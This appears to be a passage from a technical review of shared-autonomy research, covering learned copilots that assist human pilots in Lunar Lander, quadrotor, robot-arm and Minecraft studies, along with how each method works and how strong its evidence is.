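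Agreement-weighted blending still has Trautman's problem. In the obstacle example, (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are at right angles, so cos θ is 0, α is 0.5, and the robot goes straight ahead. *Assistron* (2026), which also combines a user's commands with a vision-language-action model, avoids the weighted average. The model generates movements by gradually refining random noise, and the user's command steers this process from the beginning. The result is meant to be a complete movement that is plausible according to the model and also fits the command, such as going around the obstacle on the user's side. When the robot had to put a grape in a drawer in one test, linear blending could become ineffective if the model's range of possible actions conflicted with the user's command, and the new method helped more consistently. Trautman predicted this kind of failure, although the comparison covers only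 one task.

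## Learning to assist without a model of the user or the goal

Earlier methods needed a model of the machine's dynamics, a list of goals and a model of the user. Reddy and colleagues trained a program, the copilot, to help a user, the pilot, without any of these. They argue that modeling a machine's dynamics accurately can be harder than learning the task. People may also struggle to say in advance what they want, but easily tell whether an attempt succeeded. Because people make systematic mistakes, a program that assumes their input is roughly efficient can infer the wrong goal.

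### How the copilot learns

Most of the experiments use Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The player can fire a main engine and steer left or right, which gives six possible actions. The copilot is a small neural network that takes as input eight measurements of the spacecraft, such as position, speed and tilt, and whatever the player is pressing. The position of the flags changes with every attempt and only the player can see it, so the copilot has to infer where to land from the key presses.

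The copilot starts with no information about what the key presses mean and learns from a reward with two parts. The first part, which the programmers write in advance, penalizes what is bad whatever the player wants, in this case moving fast or tilting. The second part is feedback that depends on the player's goal. The copilot has no formula for this feedback and receives only the result, which could simply be the user pressing a button after each attempt to say whether it succeeded. In the game, the software gives a large reward for landing in the right place and a large penalty for crashing or flying off the screen. This feedback comes only at the end, so the copilot needs the first part of the reward to learn from every step.

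The copilot uses Q-learning. For each action it estimates a value Q, the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and the best action at every later step. After acting, it moves its estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If tilting earns a reward of −1, the best next action is worth 50 and the discount is 0.99, the new target is −1 + 0.99 · 50 = 48.5. The copilot needs no model of the dynamics because it learns from observed results. It can also learn from actions the player chose, which suits shared control. The usual version for neural networks updates after every step, which can make the controls lag, so Reddy and colleagues ran the updates between attempts.

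### When the copilot overrules the player

The copilot could simply take the action with the highest Q. But people steer by watching what their inputs do. If the copilot kept ignoring them, their input would get worse, and the copilot relies on that input to find the flags. So the copilot discards actions that are much worse than the best one, and from the rest it picks the action most like the player's. An action is good enough if

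Q′ ≥ (1 − tolerance) · Q′max

Here Q′ is the action's Q minus the lowest Q of any action, and Q′max is the highest Q′. The tolerance can be set anywhere from 0, where only the best action qualifies, to 1, where every action qualifies, so the player has full control.

Suppose the player presses left with the engine off while the spacecraft is falling too fast. The table uses made-up values and leaves out two of the six actions. The last column shows how many of the two controls, steering and engine, match the player's input.

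| Action | Q | Q′ | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine on | 40 | 50 | 1 |
| No steering, engine on | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| Left, engine off | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Right, engine off | −10 | 0 | 1 |

At a tolerance of 0.6, an action needs a Q′ of at least 0.4 · 50 = 20. Only the first two actions qualify. The copilot executes the first because it keeps the player's steering, in effect turning on the engine. At a tolerance of 0.9, the minimum drops to 5 and the copilot executes the player's own action.

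Unlike policy blending, this rule never averages two actions. If the player wants to go left around an obstacle and the copilot rates going right slightly higher, the copilot can still allow the player to go left while blocking a move straight ahead.

Subtracting the lowest Q keeps the rule working when every value is negative. Without it, if the best action had a Q of −10, an action would need at least 0.4 · (−10) = −4 to qualify, and none would. But the subtraction also makes the copilot's strictness depend on the worst action. If one of the omitted actions had a Q of −200, the player's action would have a Q′ of 200 out of a maximum of 240 and easily pass at a tolerance of 0.6, although the action is no better than before. Conversely, when all the actions are about equally good, the copilot may overrule the player over a trivial difference.

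The Q-values are also optimistic. They are calculated as if the copilot will take the best action from the next step on, but the rule lets the player keep choosing worse ones. Several actions that are each acceptable could therefore together cause a crash.

### Tests with simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots. The laggy pilot knew how to land but repeated its previous action 85% of the time, like someone with slow reactions. The noisy pilot took a random action 30% of the time. A third pilot only steered towards the flags and never fired the main engine.

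| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Steering only | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| None | – | 2.6% | – | 16% |

The copilot alone rarely crashed, but it almost never landed in the right place because it had no information about where that was. The laggy pilot and the copilot did better together than either did alone. Even so, about half of their joint attempts ended in neither a success nor a crash, for instance because time ran out.

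It is less clear how much the copilot learned about the pilots' intentions. Reddy and colleagues also trained copilots with one pilot and tested them with another. The laggy pilot succeeded in 31% of attempts with a copilot trained for it and in 29% with a copilot trained without any pilot. The second copilot could not have learned what key presses mean, so most of the help probably came from keeping the spacecraft stable. The steering-only pilot's results are better evidence that a copilot learned intent. That pilot succeeded in 46% of attempts with the copilot trained for it and in at most 10% with the others. But the same pairing succeeded in only 6% of attempts in the first test, so the result seems to depend heavily on the training settings.

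The copilot can also use more knowledge if it is available. Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of reading the pilot's input:

- With no knowledge of the goals or the pilot, the copilot receives the raw key presses.
- If the possible goals are known, a second network learns from examples to predict the goal from the whole sequence of states and inputs.
- If there is also a model of the pilot, the copilot gets the most probable goal from Bayesian inference.

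With the laggy pilot, both kinds of goal prediction worked better than learning from raw key presses, and Bayesian inference did best. It assumed that the pilot was nearly optimal, which was close enough to the truth. The researchers recommend using a roughly correct user model whenever one exists. Learning from raw input is therefore a fallback for tasks where nobody can supply the goals or the model.

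### Tests with people

After 20 practice attempts, twelve people then played the game 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot. The original game was too hard for them, so the researchers made the spacecraft's legs sturdier. They also trained the copilot without a pilot before refining it with data from the player. Learning from scratch would have taken too long, since the copilot for the steering-only pilot had needed 800 attempts, or up to four and a half hours of play.

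Every participant landed more often and crashed less with the copilot, and both differences were significant overall (p < .0001). Players working with the copilot also landed in the right place more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more. Without information about where to land, the copilot can avoid crashing by hovering or drifting down slowly, while a player has to take some risk to reach the flags. Participants found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too quick to slow the descent.

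This is good evidence that the copilot helps people who are new to a difficult game, but weaker evidence that it infers what they want. The researchers didn't test players with a copilot that had only the initial training, so the benefit might again have come mainly from stabilization.

In the second study, four people flew a real quadrotor. They had 30 seconds to land it on a pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair, and could see only through that camera. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the person had in mind. Again, the teams succeeded more and crashed less than people flying alone (p < .01), but they crashed more than the copilot did alone. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence mainly anecdotal because there were so few participants. The participants also had just two practice flights.

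The quadrotor study didn't really test the rule for choosing an acceptable action. The researchers set the tolerance to 1 whenever the user pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the user and the copilot took turns. Users typically turned the drone to face the object, then let go and let the copilot fly to the pad. Taking turns this way is the same as the takeover rule that Zhou and colleagues later tested with a pretrained model. It worked in the quadrotor study because the task divided neatly into aiming and landing. The game study did test the rule, because the tolerance was 0.6 while the player pressed a key.

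### Memory and unfamiliar tasks

The 2018 copilot responds only to the current key press. If a player steers left for two seconds and then lets go, the copilot loses the evidence of where the player was heading. Reddy and colleagues thought that inferring intent would generally require memory, although a copilot without memory worked better on their tasks. In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin, Dragan and colleagues gave a Lunar Lander copilot the player's last 20 inputs.

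A trained copilot may also get in the way when the user tries something new. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, give the example of a robot arm that has learned to help someone reach for cups. When the person first steers it towards the refrigerator, it treats the movement as a mistake and pulls back towards a cup. Their system learns by imitating the user's earlier movements, and it returns control to the user when the current movement doesn't resemble any of them. It needs no reward, but the user has to do each new task without help a few times first.

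### Replacing the reward with demonstrations

The 2018 method still needs feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) avoids this need with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into examples like those in its training data. The model is trained on demonstrations of good flying towards many goals, with the goals removed from the data.

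The program adds random noise to the user's action and the network then removes it, which moves the action towards what a good pilot might do in that state. With a little noise, the result stays close to the user's action. With the maximum amount, the noise erases the user's action, and the program flies well but towards a goal that doesn't depend on what the user did. The amount of noise therefore has a similar effect to the tolerance. With noise at 40% of the maximum, a laggy pilot's success rate in Lunar Lander rose from 21% to 75%.

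The improvement was smaller with people. In a study of 17 participants, success rose from 2% to 32% with the copilot, but participants still crashed in 61% of attempts. Simulated pilots know how to land and make only one kind of error, so tests with them probably overstate how much a copilot will help. In another test, 14 people used a real robot arm to try to place a disk on one of two posts. They succeeded 89% of the time alone and every time with help, and they finished faster with help.

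Using demonstrations doesn't always remove the need for a reward. For Lunar Lander, Yoneda and colleagues got their demonstrations from an expert program they had trained with a reward. The method is most useful when good demonstrations already exist, and it can only help with goals they cover. The repeated noise removal also takes time, but according to Zhou and colleagues, a later system made this kind of assistance fast enough for real-time use.

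### Helping by giving the user more control

Dragan and her colleagues also looked for a reward that doesn't depend on the user's goal. Du and colleagues chose empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens. In a simple world without randomness, it is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in a given number of steps. If blocks confine a person to two reachable squares, their empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A robot that moves a block so they can reach eight squares raises it to 3 bits, and it can do this without knowing which square they want.

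In a simulation like this, with blocks on all four sides of the person, a robot that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was one of them. If it wasn't, the success rate fell to 55%. Sometimes the robot put a block on top of the goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence. The robot that maximized empowerment always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inferring robot when its candidates included the true goal.

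For Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues added a small empowerment bonus to the copilot's reward. They estimated empowerment by simulating ten random flights from each state and measuring how widely the final positions varied. Twenty people succeeded in 33% of attempts with this copilot and 17% with one that had no bonus (p < .0001). The bonus made the copilot better at stabilizing the spacecraft, though some players noticed they had less control over steering. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. The simulated flights also require a model of the dynamics, which the 2018 method did not need.

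*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which Dragan co-authored, replaces these simulations with neural networks that learn how the person's actions affect later states. It also measures how much influence the person has when acting as they actually do, rather than the most they could have. The paper includes a proof that increasing this influence guarantees a certain level of average reward over a long enough period. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, which doesn't fit tasks like landing a spacecraft, where the person cares about very few of the places it could end up.

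Dragan and her colleagues have since applied the idea to programming assistants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to complete code only as far as it is predictable, then stop and let the programmer make the next decision. In a user study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

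Empowering one person can disempower another, for example if a robot clears one person's path by blocking someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that assistants reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of simulated environments, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

### Users who adapt

People change what they do as they learn how an assistant behaves. Reddy and colleagues left this adaptation for future work, and *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) uses it. The method starts with a random mapping from the user's commands to the machine's actions, lets the user practise with it, and then adjusts it. It scores each mapping by the mutual information between the user's commands and the resulting changes of state, which is how much one reveals about the other. This requires no reward or knowledge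 of the task. A keyboard with scrambled keys can type as many letters as a normal one, but people hesitate and make more errors on it, so their commands become less consistent and the score falls.

Across 540,000 examples of people using existing interfaces, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with task success, which makes it useful but a poor substitute for knowing what the user wants. In a study with 12 people, the method learned a usable mapping for a distorted computer mouse in under 30 minutes, although the study compared it only with a random mapping. The first author also learned to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures, which shows that an expert can do so.

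Adaptation can also make users worse at the task. If a copilot quietly corrects a bad input, the user may conclude that the input was right. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) guides learners towards situations where help makes a large difference to their results, then reduces the help there. Simulated learners in Lunar Lander flew better unassisted with this method than with the 2018 copilot. In two simulated driving tasks with 60 people, learners' unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as with policy blending, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised alone.

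*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where both the person and the assistant learn. It gives efficient methods by which the two can approach at least 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. But the person also has to follow a prescribed learning method, which real users are unlikely to do.

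### Bringing the models back

Recent systems still use a learned copilot but bring back models of the user or the goal, now learned from data. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, train a copilot that adds small corrections to the user's commands. As in the 2018 work, the reward has a general part and a part for success, and the copilot receives no list of goals. But it trains in simulation with a simulated user that copies commands from less than five minutes of recorded teleoperation. In a study with 16 people, the copilot helped beginners mesh gears and insert pegs more reliably, and helped experienced operators tighten nuts faster. The method suits these tasks because users can easily bring the part to the right place but struggle with the last millimetre.

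Learning from raw input is much harder when the copilot must infer a complicated goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), with Dragan as last author, studied an assistant that helps someone build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. They first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that, like the 2018 copilot, learns actions directly from reward. At first, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Even the best PPO version built only 7% of the house.

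Their own method predicts the goal separately and uses the prediction to plan. It estimates which type of block belongs at each location, rather than listing whole houses, and updates the estimate as the person builds. With a simulated builder, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate one. They particularly liked that when they removed a misplaced block, the assistant would often infer the mistake and remove the other misplaced blocks.
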